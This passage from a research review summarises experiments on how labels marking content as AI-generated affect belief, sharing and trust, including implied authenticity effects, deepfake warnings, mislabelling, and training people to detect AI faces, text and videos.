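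Averaged over all the labels, belief fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment (October 2023) and 0.25 in the second (December 2023). Willingness to share fell by 0.15 and 0.11. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.21 means that a random person who saw no label would believe the claim more than a random person who saw one about 56% of the time. For willingness to share, the figure is about 54% in the first experiment and 53% in the second.

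#### Process labels and harm labels

The first experiment compared a process label, "AI-generated", with a harm label, "False", and two labels, "Artificial" and "Manipulated", that indicated that someone had altered the content but did not mention AI. The AI label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. Only the difference between "Manipulated" and the AI label was statistically significant.

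The second experiment used labels with more closely matched wording, which stated that AI had generated the image, that the image could mislead people, or both. From the published averages, the AI statement alone lowered belief by about 0.23 standard deviations and the harm statement alone by about 0.21. A label with both statements lowered it by 0.34. Process and harm labels worked about equally well when the rest of the wording matched, and combining them helped somewhat.

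Participants seem to have treated the process label as a hint about truth. They said every label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, including labels that described only how it was made. The hint was right for these posts because all the images were misleading.

The labels differed more in their effect on sharing. The AI label lowered willingness to share by only 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment, while the other three lowered it by roughly 0.19 on average. In the second experiment, the AI label lowered it by 0.07. Neither reduction is statistically significant. Combined, they give an estimated reduction of about 0.06, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.14 to a rise of 0.02, so the AI label may still reduce sharing slightly. The advantage of harm labels is also uncertain, because most of the differences in sharing shrank in the second experiment.

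Adding a caution to a process label doesn't always make people more sceptical. In the 2025 experiment with 105 students described earlier, the most detailed labels included a warning that the image might not accurately represent real events. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* reports that students found these images no less believable than images with a basic AI label. They found pictures of protests, police and robot troops less believable than landscapes, animals and portraits, by about 0.45 points on a five-point scale. The sample was small. Every AI image also had a label, so the experiment can't show what effect a basic label has compared with no label.

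### What readers think "AI-generated" means

AI labels also make people doubt text. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first, participants saw 16 news headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT 3.5 had written half of the headlines from the text of existing news articles. Labelling the AI headlines lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points on a six-point scale. Willingness to share fell by 0.12 points, though that drop could be due to chance.

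A "False" label lowered ratings by 9.33 percentage points on average, compared with 2.66 for the AI label. Readers therefore don't take "AI-generated" to mean "false", and a platform that knows an AI post is false will lower its ratings more by labeling it "False" than by labeling it AI-generated.

The second experiment tested what readers think the label means. Some participants got no explanation. Others were told that AI had only polished a journalist's article, that it had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, or that it had chosen the topic and written everything. The label lowered ratings by 0.10 points without an explanation and by 0.08 when participants were told AI had done everything. It had no significant effect with the other two explanations. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers who see an unexplained label assume full automation. That assumption would have been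 wrong here, since ChatGPT had only summarised existing articles.

The explanations may have reassured people as well as correcting an assumption, because being told that a journalist wrote an article is a reason to trust it. Nobody received that reassurance about an unlabelled headline. When asked directly what "AI-generated" means, participants agreed most that AI had written the whole article (5.11 on a seven-point scale), but they also tended to agree that it could mean a first draft or a summary (4.77). Many readers probably have no fixed idea of what the label means and assume something close to full automation.

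In this study, mentioning human work protected perceived accuracy, but Schilke and Reimann found that mentioning human review did not protect trust in the sender. Readers may believe that a journalist checked the facts and still think less of the journalist for using AI.

#### A news report in Britain

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a random sample of 3,861 British adults drawn from a list of postal addresses, whereas most label experiments recruit people who have signed up to take online surveys. In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page designed to look like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

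The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. Interest in learning more about basic income fell by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy and general concern about misinformation barely changed. The fall in perceived accuracy did not depend on whether the article argued only in favour of basic income or gave both sides.

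Half the participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt expected this to make the label more damaging, but it weakened the label's effect. Judging from the published figures, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. The researchers suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal. Readers may also have pictured a journalist using a tool, because the explanation described news organisations as using AI "to help produce" reports. That would fit Altay and Gilardi's results.

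The lack of change in policy support is harder to interpret. Participants stated their support only once, after reading, so we can't tell whether the article persuaded anyone. If it didn't, there was no effect for a label to reduce.

### Arguments that persuade with or without a label

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, avoided this problem by measuring opinions before and after participants read a message. In 2024, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages. They told a third of the participants that an "expert AI model" had written the message and another third that a human policy expert had. They told the rest nothing about the author.

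Support for the policies moved by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Everyone read a message, so some of this shift could come from asking people the same question twice, but that would affect all three groups equally. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label, adding an estimated 0.11 points of persuasion (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). At the low end of that interval, the label would have removed about 18% of the 9.74-point shift.

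Disbelief in the labels can't explain this result, because 92% of the people who saw one believed it. A better objection is that 31% of the people who saw no label already thought AI had written the message, while 39% thought a person had and the rest were unsure. Comparing the AI label with the human label is therefore a stronger test of how authorship affects persuasion. Messages labelled as AI-written were 1.04 points less persuasive than those labelled as human-written, a difference that could be chance. Among participants who believed the label they saw, the gap was 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Believing that a person wrote a message may therefore make it slightly more persuasive, but most of the message's influence remained without that belief.

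Older participants were an exception and responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. The AI label's wording may also have softened its effect, since "expert AI model" suggests competence in a way that "AI-generated" does not. That may be why Gallegos and colleagues found no significant fall in perceived accuracy either. They also chose policies that few people had strong views on. A label might matter more for a divisive issue, where readers are looking for a reason to dismiss the other side.

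#### Misleading arguments

The messages in that experiment were accurate, so readers had no particular reason to resist them. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested misleading messages. In two experiments, 1,223 Americans read either a neutral article or a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT had produced the arguments, but the byline named either ChatGPT or a person called Alex Kennedy.

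The misleading article made readers more favourable to the theory whichever byline it carried. The effect was slightly larger under ChatGPT's name, but that difference could be due to chance. Adding ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes made no difference. A longer warning that AI can be biased and make things up lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on them.

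In the second experiment, some participants learned after reading the article that fact-checkers had found its evidence largely incorrect, and read a short list of criticisms of the theory. This correction reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with a non-significant 0.25 for the warning about AI, but the two effects are too close to show that correction works better. When participants received both, the article no longer had a detectable influence. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warning alone made people wary but didn't give them the knowledge to find the flaws in the arguments.

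### Deepfakes that influence viewers who know they are fake

A warning that a video is fake should have a stronger effect, since a fabricated confession is not evidence of a crime. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky swapped one actor's face for another's to make a 60-second video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some viewers first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group saw a version in which background noise covered the confession.

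Viewers rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". In the second of three experiments, the results for the deepfake were:

| What viewers saw | Average guilt rating | Share who thought Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Confession covered by noise | −0.29 | 10% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 87% |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 63% |
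| Deepfake, warning about this video | 0.62 | 47% |

The specific warning removed most of the video's influence. The gap between the deepfake and control groups shrank from 2.43 points to 0.91, about 37% of its original size. Some warned viewers may have doubted the warning, but others believed it and were still influenced by the video. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said they believed the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the third, which used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer admitting to eating meat, 15 of the 30 warned viewers who believed the video was a deepfake still relied on it.

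These groups were small, and the story was fictional. Viewers had almost no other information, and some may have assumed the researchers were using the video to tell them what had happened to Carter. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out this kind of explanation.

A larger follow-up reduces the first problem but keeps the fictional setting. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), Spearing, Norgard and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 1,250 British adults. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a local politician of being the driver. Some viewers saw a hybrid label warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false. They thought the politician less likely to be guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more likely than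 people who had not seen the video did.

The second experiment also varied the witness's reputation, with a voiceover introducing her as either a respected doctor or a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Compared with showing a respected doctor and no warning, the warning and the bad reputation together removed only about half of the video's influence. The warning made more difference for the doctor, probably because viewers already discounted the fraudster.

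Spearing and colleagues attribute the remaining influence to the gap a warning leaves in people's understanding of an event. Without the accusation, people don't know who drove the car, so they may keep using it for lack of another explanation. If so, a warning would work better with an alternative account, such as evidence that another driver was responsible. The researchers did not test this.

### Why labels affect some content more than others

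These results make more sense given what people rely on when they judge each item. A photograph of an arrest is evidence only if a camera recorded the event, so learning that AI made the picture removes that evidence. An argument for paying student athletes relies on its reasons, and learning that AI wrote them doesn't make them any better or worse.

| Study | Labelled item | What the researchers measured | Change with an AI label or warning |
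|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Misleading images | Belief in the claim | Down 0.14 standard deviations in the first experiment |
| Altay and Gilardi | News headlines | Perceived accuracy | Down 0.21 on a six-point scale in the first experiment |
| Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt | News report | Perceived accuracy | Down 0.16 on a five-point scale |
| Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt | News report | Support for the policy | No clear change |
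| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy arguments | Support for the policy | No clear change |
| Spearing and colleagues | Misleading economics article | Agreement with the theory | No clear change |
| Clark and Lewandowsky | Deepfake confession | Belief in guilt | Down 1.5 on a seven-point scale in the second experiment |

A study of an instructional video also fits this explanation, since whether the method it taught works doesn't depend on whether the scenes were filmed. For *From AI labels to trust* (2026), Fu, Zhang and Zhang used OpenAI's Sora to make a five-minute guide to the Pomodoro method, a way of working in short timed sessions. The 617 participants found the video less authentic when an AI label stayed in the corner throughout, but the label had no direct effect on their trust in the video or their willingness to use or share its advice.

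An AI label lowers the perceived accuracy of headlines even though they are text, so a label's effect can't depend only on whether the content is a picture or text. A headline usually gives no reasons, so readers have to take the writer's word for it, much as they take a photograph as a record. Labels may matter more when people depend on the source than when they can judge the reasons for themselves.

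The trickle-down article seems to contradict this rule. Its second version relied on invented experts and statistics, including a professor whose research supposedly showed a 30% rise in innovation. Readers could not check these claims, yet ChatGPT's byline didn't make the article less persuasive. This may be because readers were asked about the theory in general, not the invented evidence. They might have doubted the professor and still thought better of tax cuts after reading the article.

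Another explanation for the whole pattern is that opinions about policy rest on values and earlier beliefs, so they may respond less to any single cue than judgments of accuracy do. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt favour this explanation for their own result. It can't be the full explanation, because the messages in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues moved opinions by almost ten points, and the label made little difference to the size of that change. To separate the two explanations, researchers could put the same label on a photograph, a bare claim and a reasoned argument about one policy, then measure both factual beliefs and support for the policy each time.

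The deepfakes are only a partial exception. The explanation predicts that warnings would remove their influence completely. Warnings did have their largest effect on deepfakes, but some of the influence remained. Knowing that evidence is worthless doesn't seem to be enough to make people stop using it. The small effect of labels on misleading images also has more ordinary causes. Some participants admitted missing the label at first, and others probably never believed the claims, one of which was that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. The caption also still made the claim after the label had discredited the picture.

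### How few news studies isolate the label

Few studies of AI and news have examined disclosure on its own. In *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, Licenji and Hoxha (2026) reviewed 47 studies of how AI involvement affects the credibility of news or trust in it. Thirty-six looked only at authorship, for example by comparing articles credited to AI with articles credited to journalists. Ten examined disclosure in some form, and only one of those examined it alone.

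To isolate the effect of an AI label, researchers have to show the same article with and without it. If the author changes too, they can't tell which change readers reacted to. Comparing an AI byline with a human byline is a different test, because a journalist's name may raise ratings above what an unsigned article would get.

Licenji and Hoxha could extract results on how disclosure affects credibility from only five studies. Two found no effect, two had mixed results and one found a positive effect. They had three studies on trust, of which two found no effect and one had mixed results. None of these studies found a clear negative effect, which seems to contradict the experiments on headlines and the British news report.

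The five credibility results are too different to settle the matter. The positive one tested fact-checking help from an AI model, and one of the mixed ones concerns labels that point out bias in articles. Another comes from newsrooms' descriptions of their own practices, with no experiment. Only two of the five tested a plain notice about who wrote an article, and one of those compared an AI label with a human one, so only one study compared articles with and without such a notice. The review's ten disclosure studies don't include the headline experiments or the British one. The review's finding is best read as a lack of evidence about labels on news, and the two larger studies are a better guide to how labels affect perceived accuracy.

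### Stated intentions and real sharing

All the sharing results so far come from people saying what they would do. Their answers may match real behaviour to some extent, but sharing a post in a feed takes a second, and people often do it for reasons unrelated to accuracy. When no headlines had labels, Altay and Gilardi's participants rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones on the six-point scale, but were slightly more willing to share the false ones. A label that lowers perceived accuracy by a fifth of a point is therefore unlikely to change sharing much.

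Records of real behaviour give mixed results. Carney and colleagues found that TikTok posts with an AI disclosure got fewer likes. Engagement also fell in a second 2026 study, by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit of TikTok and Instagram, reports no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok. Creators had added nearly all the labels in that audit themselves. Creators who label their posts may have different audiences or cover different subjects from those who don't, which could hide a real effect or create a false one.

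Carney and colleagues argue that the lost likes on TikTok come from a weaker bond with the creator. If so, they don't conflict with the weak effect on intentions in the image experiments, where participants had no connection to whoever posted the image. Likes also measure approval, so someone can stop liking a creator's AI posts without believing them any less.

Labels in a real feed are easier to miss than labels in a survey. Viewers in the deepfake follow-up had to look at the warning for at least five seconds before the video began. On Instagram, only 60% of labels were directly visible in the summer 2026 audit. At that rate, if a visible label lowers belief by 0.21 standard deviations and a hidden one has no effect, the average reduction across all labelled posts would be about 0.13 standard deviations.

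A platform could measure the effect on sharing directly by showing a label to a random half of the people who see a post. It would also have to ask some of them whether they believed the post, because it can't tell from the number of shares whether the people who shared it thought it was true.

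## What do AI labels do to unlabelled and truthful content?

When a platform labels some AI posts, readers may become more likely to believe that unlabelled posts are real, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. Suppose that 20 of the 100 posts in a feed are AI-made and the platform labels seven of them, which is close to the labelling rate for deepfakes in the summer 2026 audit. A reader who assumes that the 93 unlabelled posts are real is wrong about 13 of them (14%).

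A small rise in belief makes sense. Before the platform added labels, a random post had a 20% chance of being AI-made, and an unlabelled post now has a 14% chance. If a is the share of posts that are AI-made and s is the share of those that carry a label, then:

chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made = a(1 − s) / (1 − as)

Readers make a mistake if they treat the 14% chance that an unlabelled post is AI-generated as zero. Whether this leaves them worse off depends on how they judged posts before. Someone who used to believe that every post was real was wrong about 20 posts and is now wrong about 13. Someone who used to catch 60% of AI posts unaided missed eight and will miss 13 after switching to labels alone, but will also stop mistaking real posts for AI.

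### From fact-check warnings to AI labels

The idea comes from research on warnings about false news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) pointed out that false stories are much easier to write than to check, so most will never carry a warning. In their mathematical model, readers revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Whatever these readers believed at first, they believe a headline less if it carries a warning and more if it doesn't.

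The researchers then showed 24 headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans. One group saw no warnings. For the other group, six of the 12 false headlines carried a notice that fact-checkers disputed them. This group rated those six as less accurate than the first group did, and rated headlines without a notice as more accurate. A second experiment, with 1,568 people, found the same pattern in willingness to share. Many participants thought the headlines without warnings had been verified. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as "TRUE", far fewer people thought this and the effect disappeared.

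In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested the same idea with AI images. In April 2025, 877 German Instagram users each saw 12 Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Six had real news photographs and six had AI-generated or AI-altered images. A control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images were labelled, as "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other. For each post, participants said whether the event in the picture had really happened.

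Both labels lowered belief in the images that carried them by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations). Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations (95% interval 0.014 to 0.100). This implied authenticity effect was about a fifth as large as the labels' direct effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues put the implied truth effect in the first headline experiment at about a third of the warning effect.

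The figure of 0.019 may slightly understate the effect of seeing a label. The posts appeared in random order, so about a quarter of the unlabelled images in the label groups came before the first label. The paper's formula seems to count these images too, although no label could have affected how people responded to them.

It is less clear that the labels increased belief in unlabelled fakes. Belief in real photographs rose by 0.024, which is welcome because all of them showed real events. Belief in unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two increases could also be due to chance, so the experiment can't show which kind of image gained more.

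#### When do the gains outweigh the losses?

By a rough calculation, a platform has to label more than about 17% of AI images for the labels to do more good than harm. If it labels a share s of them, average belief in AI images falls by 0.092 × s because of the labelled images and rises by 0.019 × (1 − s) because of the unlabelled ones. At 35%, the reduction is about 0.032 and the increase about 0.012.

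This calculation assumes that the effects stay the same at any labelling rate, although the experiment tested only 50%. It also treats all AI images as equally harmful. People who want to deceive have the most reason to avoid labels, so the unlabelled images may include the most harmful ones.

Two other projects reached different conclusions about unlabelled images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found almost no overall effect, which they attribute to two opposing reactions. Labels implied that later unlabelled AI images were authentic, but also made people more sceptical in general.

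This last result does not necessarily conflict with the German one. Sanderson and colleagues looked at unlabelled AI images, and Pawelczyk and colleagues also found no clear rise in belief for those. Belief in unlabelled content as a whole can therefore rise even if belief in the fakes rises little or not at all.

#### Marking real photographs

The headline research suggests marking real content as well, as a remedy. YouTube has begun to show a "Captured with a camera" notice when provenance data confirms that a video was filmed with one. In the feed of 100 posts, suppose the platform also marks 28 of the 80 real ones, the same 35% rate as for AI posts. That leaves 52 real posts and 13 AI posts unmarked, so 20% of the unmarked posts are AI-made, the same share as before any labelling, and readers can no longer infer anything from a missing mark.

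If the platform marked 56 of the 80 real posts, 35% of the unmarked ones would be AI-made. Readers would have good reason to be more suspicious of unmarked posts, including the 24 real ones. This would be unfair to photographers whose cameras don't add provenance data or whose files lost it on upload.

### When readers use the label to judge the claim

An AI label doesn't show whether a post's claim is true, since a real photograph can have a false caption and an AI image can illustrate a true story. *Detection and Spill-Over Effects of AI-Generated Images in Political Messages* mentions photojournalists and charities that cannot use photographs of an event, or choose not to for ethical reasons.

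*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) paired true and false claims with AI and human-made images. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the United States and the EU each judged 24 posts, six of each of the four combinations. One group saw no labels, and a second saw labels on all the AI images and no others. A third group saw labels on only two-thirds of the AI images and, wrongly, on a third of the human-made ones.

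The table compares the first group with the other two combined. The percentages are approximate because they were converted from the published odds ratios, assuming a typical participant and post.

| Type of post | Believed the claim, no labels | Believed the claim, labels present |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 16% | 14% |
| False claim, human-made image | 28% | 32% |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 40% |
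| True claim, human-made image | 35% | 36% |

Labels improved accuracy on the first kind of post and reduced it on the second and third. The change in the last row could be due to chance. Participants' ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, from a d′ of 0.47 to 0.41. They seem to have used the label as a shortcut, believing claims less when the image had a label and more when it didn't. If labels had encouraged them to think harder about each claim, accuracy should have improved in every row.

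The second row also shows why extra trust in unlabelled photographs did no visible harm in the German experiment, where all the real photographs showed real events. Höltervennhoff and colleagues, however, included real photographs with misleading captions, and people became more likely to believe those captions. They suggest that participants may have expected the platform to label every false claim, or that the labels drew attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception.

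How much harm labels do on a real platform depends on its mix of posts. Few news organisations illustrate true stories with realistic AI images, so the five-point loss in the third row may not matter much yet. Photographs with false captions, however, are common. If a feed contained as many false claims with real photographs as with AI images, the loss on those with photographs would roughly cancel the gain on those with AI images.

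The experiment may have exaggerated how much people rely on labels, because the researchers asked participants to find false claims and told them about the labelling system. But *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports that labels lowered belief in posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. Altay and Gilardi similarly found that an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of both true and false headlines. They found no spillover to unlabelled headlines, so the effect on unlabelled content may be specific to images.

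#### Science posts on Chinese social media

In one experiment, AI labels made false posts more credible. In the spring of 2024, 433 Chinese participants each read eight posts about food safety and disease prevention. GPT-4 had written all of them in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. Each post was randomly assigned to appear with or without a red notice saying that it was AI-generated.

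The notice lowered the credibility ratings of accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and, judging from the published estimates, raised those of false posts by about 0.71. Participants rated accurate posts about 0.84 points higher than false ones without the notice, and about the same with it.

The researchers suggest that participants saw AI as objective, which gave false claims that sounded factual more authority. Accurate posts may have lost credibility because people thought AI lacked a human expert's judgment. Favourable attitudes to AI in China could also explain why the result differs from those of Western studies. In line with this, labelled accurate posts lost more credibility among participants with more negative views of AI.

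The experiment had only four false posts, two on each subject. Labelling raised their credibility by about 1.05 points for food safety but only about 0.37 for disease prevention, so the effect depended heavily on the material. Most other label experiments found that labels lowered belief or did not change it. The result justifies repeating the test outside Western countries, but it is too little evidence to show that labels generally make false claims more credible in China.

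### Wrong and unclear labels

People are bad at noticing whether a labelling system works. In a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 67% of participants who saw only correct labels said some AI images lacked a label, compared with 72% of those in a group where a third of the labels were missing. In the first group, 49% thought some human-made images were wrongly labelled as AI, compared with 53% in the second. The questions may have prompted participants to suspect errors, but the two groups still answered similarly.

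Participants also continued to rely on the labels when many were wrong. The group that saw labelling errors was more likely than the correctly labelled group to believe false claims with AI images, because a third of those images had no label. The two groups did not differ reliably for human-made images, but each participant saw only four wrongly labelled ones, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

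Sanderson and colleagues found that AI labels made people think humans had played a smaller part in creating an image, whether or not AI had made it. A photographer whose work is wrongly labelled can therefore lose credit for it. Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI info" after users complained that the company had wrongly flagged their photographs.

Viewers may sometimes notice that a label is wrong. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026), 30 people looked at real and AI-generated faces with a correct label, a wrong label or none. The P3, a brain response associated with reassessing what one is seeing, was stronger for wrongly labelled faces than for unlabelled ones.

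Mitrevska and colleagues deliberately chose AI faces that an earlier group of 169 people had consistently recognised as artificial, although they describe the faces themselves as giving no reliable clue to their source. The viewers may therefore have seen that the label contradicted the picture. They would be less likely to notice the error with a more convincing fake.

In *The paradox of AI content labeling*, Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that ambiguous AI labels made people more likely to avoid content than clear labels or no labels did. Their two experiments, with 760 people, used simulated versions of TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili. The researchers attribute the avoidance to the discomfort of conflicting information. China's "suspected AI" notices could therefore drive viewers away from real videos.

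### Distrust in a mixed crowd

Suspicion that a text is AI-generated can damage trust even when the text is unlabelled and a person wrote it. In 2019, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people real Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and varied who or what participants thought had written them.

In experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, participants trusted hosts about as much when they thought AI had written every profile as when they thought people had written them all. They lost trust in the hosts they thought had used AI only when they believed that AI had written some profiles and people had written others, according to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024). Jakesch and colleagues called this the Replicant Effect.

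A likely reason is that people judge hosts against each other. A host who uses AI may seem lazier or less open than one who doesn't, but if every host uses it, guests can't use it to tell them apart. Labelling only some AI content makes a feed look similarly mixed. The finding also suggests that the penalty could shrink if almost everyone used AI and readers knew it, though the experiments predate ChatGPT and participants had to imagine a kind of AI writing few had seen.

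Joos and colleagues contrast this result with a larger 2024 experiment by Li and Yang, in which an AI label had no significant effect on how accurate or credible readers found articles. The two results are compatible because the first concerns guests' trust in a host they might stay with, while Li and Yang measured belief in a text.

#### Human writers under suspicion

Participants trusted the Airbnb hosts less when they believed the hosts had used AI, even though the profiles were human-written. The same can happen to any writer whose style looks AI-generated. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) notes that readers often rely on wordiness and grammatical mistakes to guess whether AI wrote a text, although neither is a reliable sign, so suspicion may fall more on people who naturally write in certain ways.

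Readers in the LinkedIn experiment suspected AI use in 50% of AI-edited posts and 25% of human ones. At those rates, readers of a feed where 20 of 100 posts were AI-edited would suspect 10 AI-edited posts and 20 human ones, so two thirds of their suspicions would be wrong.

Zhu and Molnar's participants rated a sender lower even when they had learned only that the email might be AI-written. A human writer can do little about this, because few readers can check a denial. Focus groups held by Höltervennhoff and colleagues before their survey raised the related problem of artists' work being wrongly labelled, and one group wanted a way to appeal such labels.

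### Real recordings and trust in the news

Viewers who know that convincing fakes exist may dismiss genuine evidence. As described earlier, reviewers mistook real crisis footage for AI in 23% of judgments. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also cite two studies in which warnings about deepfakes made people more sceptical of real and fake videos alike, because they couldn't tell the two apart.

This scepticism could help someone caught on a genuine recording, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Clark and Lewandowsky's deepfake confession experiment offers indirect evidence. A general warning that deepfakes exist lowered viewers' belief in the official's guilt almost as much as a warning about that particular video. The general warning contained no evidence about the confession, so it might also have protected a guilty official from a real recording. But the video was fake, and the warning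 may have prompted some viewers to look for flaws that a real recording wouldn't have.

Doubt about true content is already common. An analysis of 67 papers by Pfänder and Altay, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found that people are more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' own experiment, participants in all groups leaned towards calling claims false. Measures against misinformation can increase this doubt. Hoes and colleagues found that the three measures they tested reduced belief in false information but also made people more suspicious of authentic information.

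Such doubt could lower trust in all news, send readers to outlets they already trust, or both. Someone who can no longer judge a photograph by looking at it may trust the average photograph less and care more about who published it. The experiments on labelled images are poorly suited to testing this because the researchers blurred or removed account names, so participants had no familiar newspaper to turn to and could judge only the picture, the caption and the label. To test it, researchers would need to show people convincing fakes and then record which news sites they visit over the following weeks.

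A trusted outlet could also lose this advantage through its own mistakes. Some focus group participants said repeated labelling errors would make them question the newspaper that published the images. They said their trust would suffer most if an otherwise credible institution shared AI images without a label.

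## Can training or detection software catch what people miss?

Training usually makes people somewhat better at recognising AI content, but some lessons also make them distrust real photographs. The best detection software makes far fewer mistakes than most people do on text that a model wrote from scratch. It is much less reliable on text that a person wrote and a model then reworked.

### Lessons and feedback

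Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, taught 524 people to recognise AI-generated faces. They randomly assigned each person to one of five image generators and one of two lessons. The general lesson was a five-minute video about flaws from all five generators, followed by ten practice questions. The specific lesson was a shorter video about one generator, followed by five practice questions. Before the lesson, and again afterwards with new pictures, participants judged ten single faces as real or fake and chose the real face in ten pairs.

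| Generator | Single faces, general lesson | Single faces, specific lesson | Pairs, general lesson | Pairs, specific lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% | 62.0% → 74.1% | 62.0% → 74.6% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% | 67.5% → 81.6% | 66.5% → 89.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% | 79.2% → 86.8% | 77.8% → 93.7% |
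| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% | 92.7% → 93.2% | 97.2% → 98.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% | 80.8% → 85.3% | 89.1% → 96.1% |

Newer generators did not always produce more convincing faces. Faces from the oldest, StyleGAN2, were the hardest to detect before the lesson, and those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 were the easiest. Guo and colleagues examined 100 faces from each generator. More than half of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5 looked too perfect, which people can notice at a glance. StyleGAN2's flaws were mostly small, such as mismatched earrings. The StyleGAN faces may also have been harder to detect because the real photographs came from a collection that StyleGAN's developers had assembled to train it.

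Accuracy rose in 19 of the 20 comparisons, and 13 of the 20 changes were statistically significant. On single faces, the change in accuracy was better with the specific lesson than with the general one, by 14.8 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 11.3 points for GPT-5. For the three older generators, the difference between lessons could be due to chance.

The specific lesson covered the generator that made all the fakes in the test. It would lack that advantage in daily life, where someone scrolling through a feed doesn't know which generator made a picture. The experiment also had no untrained group, so practice or easier pictures in the second test could explain part of the gains.

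Five months later, 342 of the participants repeated the second test without another lesson. Accuracy changed by −7.3 to +6.4 points, depending on the generator, lesson and format, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Results on 20 new pictures were similar. With only about 34 people per group, however, the study could have missed a moderate decline. People who had done well may also have been more willing to return.

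Feedback can help with text too. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each, one written by GPT-4o and the other by a person. Participants who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who got no feedback until the end. For the feedback group, the odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each pair.

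Feedback also gave people a better sense of when they couldn't tell. Without it, people's most confident answers were right less than half the time. These participants tended to assume the more readable passage was human, and a few were wrong about most pairs. With feedback, people relied less on readability, and their most confident answers were right much more often.

People who have been told which videos are deepfakes still misjudge many of the videos when they see them again. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to judge 40 videos, half of them deepfakes, and gave them the answer after each one. When the participants judged the same videos again in a new order, their accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 68.0%. In a repeat with 40 videos from another collection, it rose from 59.5% to 68.2%. Participants could have scored 100% by remembering the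 answers, but in the first collection they misjudged 18% of the videos they had previously judged correctly.

### Better judgment or more suspicion?

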